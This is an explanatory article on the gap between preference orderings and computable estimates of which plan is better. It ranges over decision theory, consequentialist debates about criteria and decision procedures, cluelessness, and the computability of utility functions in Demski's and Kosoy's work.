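# Preference orderings and feasible estimates of which plan is better

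## What is the difference between a preference ordering and an estimate of it?

A preference ordering ranks options by specifying, for any two it covers, which is better or that they are equally good. Economists use preference orderings to describe what people want, moral philosophers to describe what is good, and computer scientists to specify what a planning program should aim at. The options are often plans, such as a delivery route, a vaccination programme or a way to spend a budget. Someone who has to choose between two plans by a deadline may be unable to work out in time which ranks higher. The chooser acts on an estimate, which is a judgment about the two plans from a procedure that finishes with the time and computing power available. The estimate can differ from the ordering. Researchers study this difference in decision theory, ethics, computer science and AI alignment, the field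 that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### Preferences and utility

Decision theorists usually build an ordering out of a single relation, "at least as good as". If A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, then A is better. If each is at least as good as the other, they tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions that such a relation has to meet to put a set of options in order:

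- *Completeness*: for any two options in the set, at least one is at least as good as the other. No pair goes unranked.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

People dispute both. Someone may find no ranking between teaching two more people to read and having two more people reach the age of sixty, and then completeness fails. The classic defence of transitivity is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, pays to swap C for B, and pays to swap B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. (The argument assumes that she will always pay something for a stamp she prefers, whatever trades she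 has already made, and critics question that.)

A case on the other side involves 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar, the next with one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker calls each pair of neighbours equally good, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. One reading is that there is an ordering by sugar content, and tasting is too coarse a test to detect the differences between neighbours. A drinker who cares about the taste rather than the sugar can reject that reading.

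A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that better outcomes get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. At this stage the numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, so averaging them makes no sense. Suppose one plan leads with equal chances to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the top outcome's number from 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second plan now has the higher average.

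John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in 1944 by asking about lotteries, an idea that Frank Ramsey had put forward in 1926. Take a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 3/4. The numbers now measure distances as well as order, and one can average them. To get the expected utility of a plan, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome under the plan, and add up the products:

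$$EU(\text{plan}) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

Here $O_k$ is a possible outcome, $p_k$ its probability if the agent adopts the plan, and $u$ the utility function.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which a person's preferences fit this formula. The preferences, which now range over lotteries, must be complete and transitive. They must also be continuous, meaning that if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Finally, they must satisfy independence, which means that if B is at least as good as A, mixing the same chance of a third prize into both leaves B at least as good as A. If and only if all four conditions hold, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

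Independence is the condition that people most famously violate. Many prefer a certain 2,400 dollars to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars removed from both options, so independence rules out this pair of preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, some theorists redescribe the outcomes to include regret, and others, such as Lara Buchak, change the formula so that an agent's attitude to risk enters it separately. Decision theorists can use "criterion" to mean any formal rule that determines which of two plans ranks higher, so a risk-weighted formula is as much a criterion as expected utility is.

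The theorem starts with preferences and derives numbers from them. People who design planning programs mostly do the reverse, writing down utilities and probabilities first and then using the formula to rank plans.

### Actions, plans and policies

An action is a single thing an agent does at one time. A plan is a set of actions the agent adopts together, some of which may depend on what it observes along the way. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it could meet.

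Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) use the example of an office robot that moves around a ring of five locations, one of which is a mailroom where mail may or may not be waiting. That gives ten possible states. "Move clockwise" is an action. A robot without sensors could only follow the simplest kind of plan, a fixed sequence of moves that it carries out whatever happens. "Move clockwise in these two locations and counterclockwise in the other three" is a policy because it gives an action for every state.

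With ten states the difference between a plan and a policy hardly matters. It matters a great deal as the number of features grows, because each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, considers an agent that can take account of only 300 such features, far fewer than a person uses. It can distinguish 2^300 situations, about 10^90, and a policy needs an instruction for each. Pollock sets that against an estimate of 10^78 elementary particles in the universe. A plan is silent about most situations, which is why a real agent can hold one in memory. (It also raises the question whether one can judge a plan apart from the agent's other plans. Pollock thinks not.)

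### The criterion and the estimate

Consider two bets on the 10^100th digit of π. Bet A pays 100 dollars if the digit is 7, and bet B pays 100 dollars if it is anything else. The definition of π determines the digit, so it also determines which bet pays. An agent that knew everything its knowledge implies would assign an expected utility of 100 dollars to one bet and zero to the other. The criterion therefore ranks one bet above the other, although nobody knows which.

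Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives each candidate for this digit a probability of about 1/10, and an agent with a minute to choose can do the same. The agent then values bet A at 10 dollars and bet B at 90, so it estimates that B is better and takes it. This estimate is sensible, but it is wrong if the digit is 7.

An estimate depends on the procedure used and how long it runs. Two agents with the same criterion and the same information can reach different verdicts on the same pair, and one agent can reverse its verdict after another hour of work. These differences in the estimate don't change the preference ordering. If someone computed the digit, the estimate might change from B to A, but A would have been the better bet all along.

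Comparing two plans also takes less information than valuing each one, because the agent only has to know which is better. It can ignore drawbacks that both plans share, and a rough estimate is good enough if the difference between the plans is large.

### What a chooser may not know

It is easy to run together several kinds of ignorance here, and only some of them open a gap between the criterion and a bounded agent's estimate. (A bounded agent is one with limited time, memory and computing power.)

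A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit does not know what the weather will do. Expected utility allows for this kind of uncertainty about the world, because probabilities are among its inputs. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that these probabilities need not come from a known lottery. If a person's preferences over acts meet his axioms, we can derive from them a utility function and a unique set of probabilities for the possible states of the world. Expected utility can therefore rank two plans for someone who does not know how either will turn out, and the better plan may still end badly. The method works less well when the agent has never thought of some outcomes, because they are missing from the list it sums over.

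**Consequences of what the agent already knows.** The digit of π is an example. The agent has all the facts about the world that it needs and lacks only the derivation, so no observation would help. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* describes this as uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs. It points out that this uncertainty enters ordinary reasoning early, because judging how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis requires knowing how probable the hypothesis makes that evidence, and therefore what the hypothesis implies.

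Standard probability theory has no room for uncertainty about logical truths, because it assigns probability 1 to all of them, however hard the proof. Savage saw that this was a problem for his own theory, whose postulates imply that a person should act in accordance with all the logical implications of what they know. Someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would then have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking treats Savage's problem as entirely general. It applies to comparing two plans because the agent may have every probability and utility the formula needs and still not have done the calculation.

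An agent's values may not be specific enough to rank the two plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by how they could be completed. Sometimes there is exactly one way, and reflection or inference would find it. This case is like an uncomputed digit of π, since a full ordering exists and the person has not worked it out. Sometimes there are several ways to fill the gap and nothing selects one of them. And sometimes there is no way, because the person cannot compare the options, for example the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. In the last two cases, more computing power does not help, because there is no answer to compute.

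Many philosophers represent an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent's values rank one plan above another if every function in the set favours it, and leave the pair unranked if the functions conflict.

### The greasy blocks

Pollock describes a planning problem that raises almost all of these issues. There are 300 numbered blocks on a table and 300 buttons with matching numbers. Pushing a button costs 2 dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove the corresponding block, and each block removed earns 100 dollars. Each block has a 0.5 probability of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block, but it removes a greasy one with probability 0.1. The agent gets 300 chances to push a button. Between pushes, it can pay 1 dollar to look at the table and see which blocks remain, but not which are greasy.

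Utility here means dollars. One plan is to push every button once. The other is to choose 150 buttons and push each twice.

A first push removes its block with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = 53 dollars. Pushing every button once is worth 300 × 53 = 15,900 dollars. A second push on the same button can help only if the block is still there, which has probability 0.45. A block that is still there must be greasy, so the second push adds 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 to the probability of removal and is worth 0.045 × 100 − 2 = 2.50 dollars. The other plan, which pushes 150 buttons twice, is worth 150 × (53 + 2.50) = 8,325 dollars, a little over half as much.

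No plan is worth more than 15,900 dollars. If an agent looks after a push and sees that the block is still on the table, it gains only 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8 dollars from pushing again. So no push is worth more than 53 dollars, there are at most 300 pushes, and looking only costs money.

Pollock reports that everyone he gave this problem to quickly found the best plan, while none of the decision-theoretic planning programs he surveyed, which date from the 1990s and early 2000s, could solve it. Many of them searched for a policy. By Pollock's count, the agent could reach more than 301^300 (about 10^744) states of knowledge, and a policy must cover them all. That count looks too high, because it allows up to 300 pushes on every block when the agent has only 300 pushes in total. Even so, there are about 10^179 ways to distribute 300 pushes over the blocks, and a policy covering that many states would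 still be too large to store.

Looking only at fixed sequences of pushes doesn't help either. Pollock notes in *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning* that the order of the pushes makes no difference, so 300! sequences, about 10^614, tie for best. A program that has to check each of them against the others will not finish. Solving the problem for one block and copying the answer also fails, because pushing until the block comes off is worthwhile when there is only one block on the table, but not when the same pushes have to be divided among 300 blocks.

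Pollock argues that people find the problem easy partly because they consider only the states their chosen plan might lead to. Another reason may be that the value of the whole plan is the sum of the values of the pushes, even when the blocks are not independent. Pollock gives a variant in which the agent knows that exactly half the blocks are greasy, so every removal changes the odds for the remaining blocks. He calculates that one standard way of encoding this problem would need 2^300 separate probabilities. The calculation by hand stays the same, because each block still has an even chance of being greasy at the outset and averages still add up. The two plans are still worth 15,900 and 8,325 dollars. Most pairs of plans lack this structure, and complexity theory has results on how hard the comparison can then become.

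The same two plans can be ranked even if the criterion is incomplete. Suppose the owner of the table has not settled the value of a cleared block, v dollars. Pushing every button once removes 165 blocks on average and is worth 165v − 600. Pushing 150 buttons twice removes 89.25 blocks on average and is worth 89.25v − 600. The first plan is better for every positive v, so the owner can choose between them without settling v. But pushing every button once is better than doing nothing only if v is above about 3.64 dollars. If the owner's values allow any v from 1 to 100 dollars, no calculation can rank pushing every button once against doing nothing until the owner decides more precisely what a cleared block is worth.

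## Can a standard of choice be correct if nobody can apply it?

One of the two bets on a remote digit of π ranks above the other, and nobody can find out which. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether a standard can be correct when people cannot apply it, mostly because of act utilitarianism. On this view, an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent would do more good. It is a form of consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences, either its own or those of something related to it, such as a motive or a rule. Since the consequences of an act run on indefinitely, nobody has ever finished comparing two acts in this way. Some critics conclude that the theory must be wrong. The standard defence separates two things:

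- A *criterion of rightness* specifies what makes an act right.
- A *decision procedure* is the series of steps an agent goes through to reach a choice.

*Reflections on Consequentialism* (Bergström 1996) traces the distinction back to Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century. Eugene Bales and Peter Railton, who made it standard, both use a criterion based on what an act would in fact bring about. This criterion is harder to apply than expected utility. If a storm that no forecast showed kills a mountaineer, the climb was the wrong choice by their criterion, even if it had the higher expected utility.

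### The drowning man and the regress

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered critics who rejected the theory because trying to apply it leads to practical difficulties or paradoxes. He went through their arguments in a Polish article, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* ("What should we expect of act-utilitarianism?", 1973).

One argument concerns a drowning man. A bystander who sits down to compare the consequences of helping and not helping has in effect chosen not to help, so trying to apply the theory leads the bystander to do what it counts as wrong. Even when there is no hurry, there are always more options to compare, such as whether to take one step to the left or two.

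Another argument is that calculating leads to a regress. A utilitarian who can do A or B wants to calculate first which is better. Calculating is itself an act, C, which the agent could do or skip, so the agent has to weigh A, B and C. That weighing is a further act, D, and so on. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart recommended rules of thumb, such as keeping promises, for cases where there is no time to think or thinking isn't worth the trouble. The critics replied that the agent must still decide each time whether to follow the rule or examine the case, which restarts the regress.

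Richard Brandt gave a third argument, about a Frenchman in wartime England. The government has asked everyone to save fuel by keeping their rooms no warmer than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that nearly all the English will comply, that a few warm rooms will not affect the war, and that he may therefore heat his to 70°F. If everyone reasoned this way, England would lose the war.

Bales responds by asking what a moral theory is for, rather than by trying to repair the calculations. He cites Socrates, who wanted Euthyphro to tell him what makes pious acts pious. Act utilitarianism, as people usually state it, is likewise an account of what makes right acts right, and it leaves open how to find them. Someone could accept it and still decide by tossing a coin or following rules without exception, if that led to more right acts. The critics object to one particular procedure, estimating and comparing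 the consequences of each alternative case by case. They may be right that it works badly, but here that means it fails to pick out the right acts, so they already assume a criterion of rightness when they object.

This answers the arguments from the drowning man and the regress, but it does less to answer the one about the Frenchman. Bales points out that if everyone turned up the heating, the war effort would suffer, so nobody could go on assuming that the warm rooms do no harm. But if everyone else's heating has already lost the war, one more warm room makes things no worse, so the criterion may approve every act in a set that is disastrous as a whole. Bales also accepts that Brandt has found a serious fault in the criterion if it lets the Frenchman out of a shared sacrifice while others comply. Changing the decision procedure cannot fix that fault, because the objection is to how the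 criterion ranks acts.

Bales uses an analogy to argue that a theory can help without being a procedure. Someone in a burning building who starts to calculate the mass of his body before jumping from a window will burn, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are useless. The analogy holds only in part, because engineers with more time can apply Newton's laws and check the result, whereas no one can ever add up all the consequences of an act.

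### Husbands, demons and the price of a well

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, addresses a different objection. In his example, John takes wonderful care of his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, he says that people should help where they are well placed to, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else. Anne might be hurt to hear this. If consequentialism requires people to think like John, it damages relationships that most consequentialists count among the best things in life.

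Railton replies by distinguishing two views. *Subjective consequentialism* prescribes a decision procedure in which people facing any choice should try to work out which available act would do the most good, and then try to do it. *Objective consequentialism* gives a criterion, by which an act is right if it would in fact do the most good of those available. Railton calls a person a sophisticated consequentialist if they want to lead the objectively best life but aren't committed to any particular way of deciding.

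Railton's example is Juan, who looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. Juan does not ask whether each kindness is for the best, but he would live differently if he came to think that his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton thinks Linda would have no reason to be hurt by this. Cocking and Oakley disagree in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* (1995). They argue that relationships differ partly in the conditions that govern them, so the problem is not confined to the agent's motives. On their view, Juan's marriage still depends on its being for the best, even if the criterion is separated from the procedure.

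Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people don't think like Kantians. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. On Railton's view, the consequentialist criterion would still be true even if nobody believed it.

Ordinary emergencies have the same structure. Someone who trains herself to help at once will sometimes do worse than if she had stopped to think, but stopping to think every time would be worse overall. Railton adds that the balance of gains and losses matters, not just how often a person acts rightly. The same is true of procedures that compare plans. A procedure that ranks seven pairs in ten correctly, and whose three mistakes each cause one death, is better than one that ranks nine in ten correctly but whose single mistake causes 100 deaths.

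In Railton's most difficult case, Juan and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she is low, and he makes an extra trip to see her. The fare could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that the well would have done more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness, and that Juan knows it. The trip is wrong by the objective criterion. But it may come from the best character Juan could have, because if he were the kind of person who would stay home and send the money, he might be more cynical and do less good over his life.

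Juan has correctly worked out which act is better but acts against the result, whereas the bystander in the drowning man case lacks the time to work it out. Limited computing power causes only the bystander's problem, so a faster reasoner would not have it.

### Which procedure should a consequentialist use?

Railton says this is a difficult empirical question. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, addresses it directly, starting from the consequentialist reply that people should decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome. Most books on consequentialism mention this reply only briefly, but Ord thinks it has large practical implications and may even mean that a consequentialist should give up calculating altogether. His doctoral thesis, *Beyond Action*, extends the idea to motives, so that people should also have the motives that lead to the best outcome.

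The regress may come back one level up, because to choose the best procedure, an agent would have to compare the consequences of using each one, which is no easier in principle than comparing acts. Railton stops the regress with habit. People develop dispositions to spend more time on some decisions than others, depending on how important they seem and how much information is available, without calculating how long to spend on each. (Computer scientists study a more exact version of the question under the name of bounded optimality.) Bales recommends looking at what has worked before in similar situations. In practice, a procedure is easier to assess than a single act because people use it many times and can keep a record of how it does, although the record is only as good as what they can observe of the outcomes.

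Some utilitarians would rather say that an act is right if it has the highest expected utility given the agent's information. This criterion deals with the unforeseen storm but not with the digit of π, where the agent lacks only the calculation. An agent who uses it therefore still needs a separate decision procedure.

Any other moral theory that gives weight to facts an agent may not know must also account for both what is right given those facts and what to do without knowing them. If there is a duty to repay debts, for example, it applies even to a debtor who has forgotten how much he borrowed.

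### Does a standard have to guide?

Bergström thinks the defence concedes too much. He imagines he is about to spend an afternoon at the cinema. With the same money he could buy a lottery ticket, choosing any of the ten thousand unsold numbers. One of them, 4711, will win a million dollars, which he could donate to Oxfam. By the objective criterion, he ought to buy that ticket, and going to the film is wrong. Bergström finds this absurd, because moral norms are supposed to guide action and this one cannot. He argues that "ought" implies "can", and "can" implies "knows how". Nobody knows how to maximise value, so he concludes that it is false that people ought to.

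The argument is weakest where it assumes that a person can do something only if he knows how. Railton counts an act as available if the agent would succeed by trying, and by that test Bergström can buy the winning ticket. The criterion also seems to matter to him even though he cannot apply it. If a friend at the lottery office told him the number, he would treat this as news about which ticket he should have been trying to buy all along, which makes sense only if one ticket was already better.

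But he can't use this to decide what to do that afternoon. He can use expected utility, at least if he knows that the winning ticket is still unsold. Each of the ten thousand tickets is then worth 100 dollars on average (more than in a real lottery), so buying one may well be better than seeing the film, and no number is better than another. Bergström himself finds some form of subjective consequentialism more plausible than the objective kind. His objection shows that an agent needs more than a criterion based on actual outcomes, which Bales and Railton never denied. It shows that the criterion is false only if a standard of rightness must also be a usable instruction, which is the point in dispute.

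Another objection accepts that a decision procedure can differ from a criterion of rightness. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should decide mainly by rules, but he finds it problematic that act-consequentialists prescribe such rules and then deny them any part in what makes acts right. On their view, someone can keep a promise because the recommended rule requires it and still have acted wrongly. The alternative is rule-consequentialism, which assesses rules by their consequences and acts by the rules.

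Railton rejects this alternative because the best rules might be ones that other people do not follow, and being the only person to follow them could then be catastrophic. The bets on π raise a further difficulty. For a digit nobody can compute, the best rule people could follow is to bet on nine possible digits rather than one. If following the best rule made a bet the better one, the bet against 7 would be better even when the digit is 7. No one would say that about a bet, but a similar claim about promises sounds more reasonable, perhaps because people rely on one another to keep them. Hooker's objection therefore has more force in ethics than in the comparison of plans generally.

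### Cluelessness

The estimates discussed so far could be wrong and still be decent guides, but James Lenman argued in 2000 that for consequentialists an estimate may be hardly any guide at all. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the argument. Some acts affect which people will exist, and their effects plausibly spread very widely and in ways no one can trace. Many of the most morally important acts are like this, and a very large number of trivial acts help to cause such acts. Holding up a driver at a crossing may change when he gets home and which child he and his wife conceive. That child may have descendants for thousands of years, so we cannot expect the effects to fade. The foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny part of the total.

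The distinction between criterion and procedure answers part of this problem. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. People who cannot refute the sceptic do not usually conclude that there is no world, and by the same reasoning ignorance of the consequences should not count against a criterion based on them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether we can track it. Both replies assume that there is a fact about what each act would have led to, an assumption Hajek calls startling in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. If there is no such fact, a criterion based on actual outcomes leaves the two acts unranked. Even if Dorsey is right,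 the agent still has to choose without knowing which act the criterion favours.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), divides the problem into simple and complex cases. In a simple case the agent's evidence about the unforeseeable effects is symmetrical. For every story in which helping the stranger leads to a distant catastrophe, there is an equally credible one in which not helping does. Write $V$ for the foreseeable advantage of one act over the other and $W$ for the unforeseeable difference, which may favour either. The expected difference between the acts is

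$$E[V + W] = E[V] + E[W],$$

and symmetry makes $E[W]$ zero. The act with the better foreseeable effects therefore has the higher expected value. Critics of this reasoning distrust the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no evidence either way, because its results can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Greaves argues that it is much less problematic in these cases than Lenman supposes.

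Suppose $V$ is 1 and $W$ is either +1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability. The first act then turns out either 1,001 better or 999 worse. Knowing $V$ doesn't help the agent predict which act will turn out better, since each has a one-half chance of doing so whichever has the foreseeable advantage. The estimate is therefore worthless in this case by the criterion Bales and Railton use, even though it exactly matches the first act's advantage in expected utility, which is 1.

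An average advantage can also show up over many choices. If someone made a million such choices and their unforeseeable effects were independent, the expected gain would be a million, with a standard deviation of a million, and the chance of coming out ahead would be about 84%. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) replies to Lenman with a statistical argument that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that people have good reason to adopt strategies based on them. The 84% depends on independence, though. If a million people follow the same rule and its distant effects all go the same way, they do not cancel out.

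The symmetry also has to be nearly exact. If the probability of the good distant outcome is 0.4995 instead of 0.5, $E[W]$ is −1 and the whole foreseeable advantage disappears. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's division into simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she thinks. If so, there may be few everyday choices that we can safely treat as simple.

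In a complex case, the agent has evidence about the distant effects, but the evidence conflicts and there is no agreed way to weigh it. Suppose a donor is choosing between mosquito nets and school fees. Preventing child deaths with nets might increase the population or lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population might speed up innovation or use up resources. Greaves considers the problem especially pressing for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time.

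Suppose the nets have a foreseeable advantage of 1, and different reasonable weightings of the evidence put $E[W]$ anywhere from −50 to +50. The expected advantage of the nets is then between −49 and +51. If the evidence supports one of these weightings and the donor has not worked out which, further thought could settle the comparison, just as computing the digit would settle the bet. If the evidence supports none of them over the others, expected value does not rank the two donations. This can happen even when the donor's values are definite, because the probabilities are indefinite.

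Separating the criterion from the procedure does not help much here. Bales advised using procedures that have worked before, but the record of past donations covers only their visible effects. A donor can still decide on visible effects alone. Symmetry justifies that in a simple case, but in a complex one the donor has evidence about the distant effects and needs some other reason to ignore that evidence.

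## Does the ordering itself have to be computable?

Bales and Railton defend standards that nobody can apply in full. A critic could make a weaker demand than usability, that a computer program could apply the standard correctly given unlimited time and memory. The ordering of the two bets on the 10^100th digit of π meets this demand, because a short program would eventually print the digit, though nobody could wait for it. Some preference orderings do not meet it, even though they can be defined in one sentence. Researchers disagree about whether a theory of rational agents should allow such orderings.

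### Approximating utilities and comparing them

A utility function is computable if some program can take any outcome and any tolerance, such as 0.01, print a number within that tolerance of the outcome's utility, and stop. The program prints approximations because a utility may be a number like √2, whose digits never end.

Such a program may not be enough to settle which of two plans is better. Suppose plan A is certain to be worth 1, while the value of plan B depends on a computer program M. B is worth 1 − 2^(−n) if M halts at step n, and 1 if M runs forever.

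B's utility is easy to approximate. To get within a thousandth of it, an algorithm can run M for ten steps. If M halts at step n, the algorithm prints 1 − 2^(−n), which is the exact utility. Otherwise, it prints 1. M could still halt at step 11 or later, so the error is at most 2^(−11), or about 0.0005. A smaller tolerance takes more steps.

Plan A is strictly better than plan B exactly when the program M halts, and otherwise the two tie. A method that could always tell whether A is strictly better could also always tell whether M halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every M. So no general method settles every comparison of this kind, even though a program can approximate the utility of each plan to any desired precision.

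Someone may still settle a particular case. Suppose M searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. A proof of the conjecture would show that the plans tie, and a counterexample would show that A is better. Without a proof, the agent can only run M. If A is better, M will eventually halt and the agent will find out, but the agent can never learn of a tie this way because M would run forever.

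The agent does not lose much by this. If it runs M for ten steps and then takes B, it gives up at most 0.0005. More generally, an agent that computes both utilities to within ε/2 and takes the plan with the higher figure ends up with a plan at most ε worse than the other. A computable utility function therefore lets the agent get as close to the better plan as it likes, provided it has the time. (Many comparisons that a program could finish would still take far too long.)

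### The button

This guarantee disappears if B is worth 0 when M halts, however late, and 1 when it never does. The agent then risks a whole unit however long it has run M. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that a theory of rational agents should allow preferences of this sort. Demski, an AI alignment researcher, is arguing against a view he calls *reductive utility*, which has three parts:

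- An agent's beliefs are about which world is actual, where a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
- A utility function assigns a number to each world.
- The utility function is computable.

He does not recall anyone setting out this view in writing, but he thinks many people assume much of it. People usually justify the third part by saying that an agent has to use its utility function in its own calculations. In *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, Richter and Wong similarly argue that economic agents cannot use a preference they cannot compute.

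In Demski's example, an agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10 no matter when, and never pressing it is worth −10. On any given day, the agent loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but if it waits forever it gets −10.

We can write each possible history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses and a 0 on every other day. A program could read the string until it found a 1 and then print 10. Given a string of zeros, it would read forever and print nothing.

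No other program can do better. Suppose one could, and we gave it the string of zeros with a tolerance of 1. It would have to print a number between −11 and −9 after reading only finitely many digits, say the first 5,000. If we then gave it a string with 5,000 zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and print the same number, but the correct answer would be 10.

The argument applies to any utility function over endless histories. A computable utility function must be continuous, meaning that for every history and every tolerance, some finite opening stretch of that history fixes the utility to within the tolerance, whatever happens afterwards. The first version of plan B meets this condition because M's halting matters less the later it happens. The button preference does not, because a press on day one million is worth as much as a press on day one. Someone who wants a species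 never to die out, and would mind its extinction equally at any date, has a preference of the same form.

Demski notes that defenders of reductive utility may welcome this result. It rules out the button preference and the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a prize doubles with every coin toss until the first head and the expected prize is infinite. They could say these preferences only cause trouble. Anyone who finds the button preference reasonable will want to drop the requirement that utility be computable.

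The distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure helps the second side. The button preference is a definite criterion because it ranks every pair of histories: all histories with a press tie, and each is better than the one without a press. The argument that an agent must be able to use its utility function assumes that the function is part of the agent's decision procedure, and many decision theorists reject that assumption. Lopez-Wild (2025), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who treats expected utility as an account of what makes choices right. On Joyce's view, the agent need not calculate anything, as long as someone who knew its preferences could represent them with probabilities and utilities. But the agent still needs something it can compute in order to act.

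### Values for propositions instead of worlds

Demski suggests letting the agent evaluate propositions, using the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, which is named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In this framework, an agent assigns a probability and a value to propositions such as "I press the button tomorrow". The framework does not need complete worlds, which would be propositions that settle every question. Its axioms in fact assume that one can always add more detail.

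The values have to fit together. If X and Y cannot both be true, the value of "X or Y" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

$$V(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,V(X) + P(Y)\,V(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

The reductive view starts with the utilities of worlds and averages them to get the values of propositions. Jeffrey and Bolker start with the values of propositions, which suits comparing plans because "I adopt plan A" is a proposition. An agent that can evaluate this proposition and "I adopt plan B" can compare the plans even if it cannot evaluate any complete world.

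The button shows how this works. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it will never press, a 1/4 chance that it will press on day one, 1/8 on day two, 1/16 on day three and so on. If p is the probability that it will ever press, its situation is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which is 0 at the start. After n days without a press, the chances still left for pressing add up to 2^(−(n+1)), against 1/2 for never pressing, so

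$$p = \frac{2^{-(n+1)}}{2^{-(n+1)} + 1/2} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^n}.$$

After three idle days, p is 1/9 and the situation is worth about −7.8. The agent can calculate this value every day, although no program computes the utility function over whole histories. It would press the button immediately, because pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth less if there is any chance that it never presses.

Demski does not claim to have solved the paradox. If delay had some benefit, an agent might expect every day to press the button later and never press it. He thinks this could happen even to an agent that used logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved claims, and that its beliefs could remain coherent throughout. He also accepts that one could require computable expectations in standard probability theory, without Jeffrey and Bolker. The important requirement for computability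 is therefore that the agent can evaluate the propositions it has to choose between, rather than whole worlds.

### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematical theory of agents, reviewed the post and found its case for the Jeffrey-Bolker framework weak. She asks how often a utility function will be uncomputable while all the expectations an agent needs are computable, and gives an example where those expectations are not computable.

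Someone picks a computer program at random, flipping a coin for each bit until the bits form a complete program. On day n, a machine presses a button if the program halts at step n. An agent can calculate the probability of any finite stretch of this history by working out what the possible programs do in that many steps. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, Ω. No program can compute Ω to arbitrary precision.

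A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so Ω is the sum of 2^(−L) over all the programs that halt. Running every program in parallel and adding up those that have halted gives a total that rises towards Ω. If someone knew Ω accurately enough, they could wait until the total was less than 2^(−50) short of it. Any program of 50 bits or fewer that was still running could then never halt, because halting would take the total above Ω. The same method would work for programs of any length, which would contradict Turing's result.

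With Demski's payoffs, leaving the button to the random program is worth 20Ω − 10. If the alternative is a certain payoff of 5, this is better exactly when Ω is above 0.75. If Ω is above 0.75, running programs will eventually confirm it. If Ω is lower, the total so far stays below 0.75, and the agent cannot tell how much further it will rise.

Kosoy's example shows that computable beliefs about every finite stretch of the future are not enough. The agent in the previous example could do the arithmetic because it started with a definite probability of never pressing. In Kosoy's example, the agent has to derive that probability, and no program can compute it.

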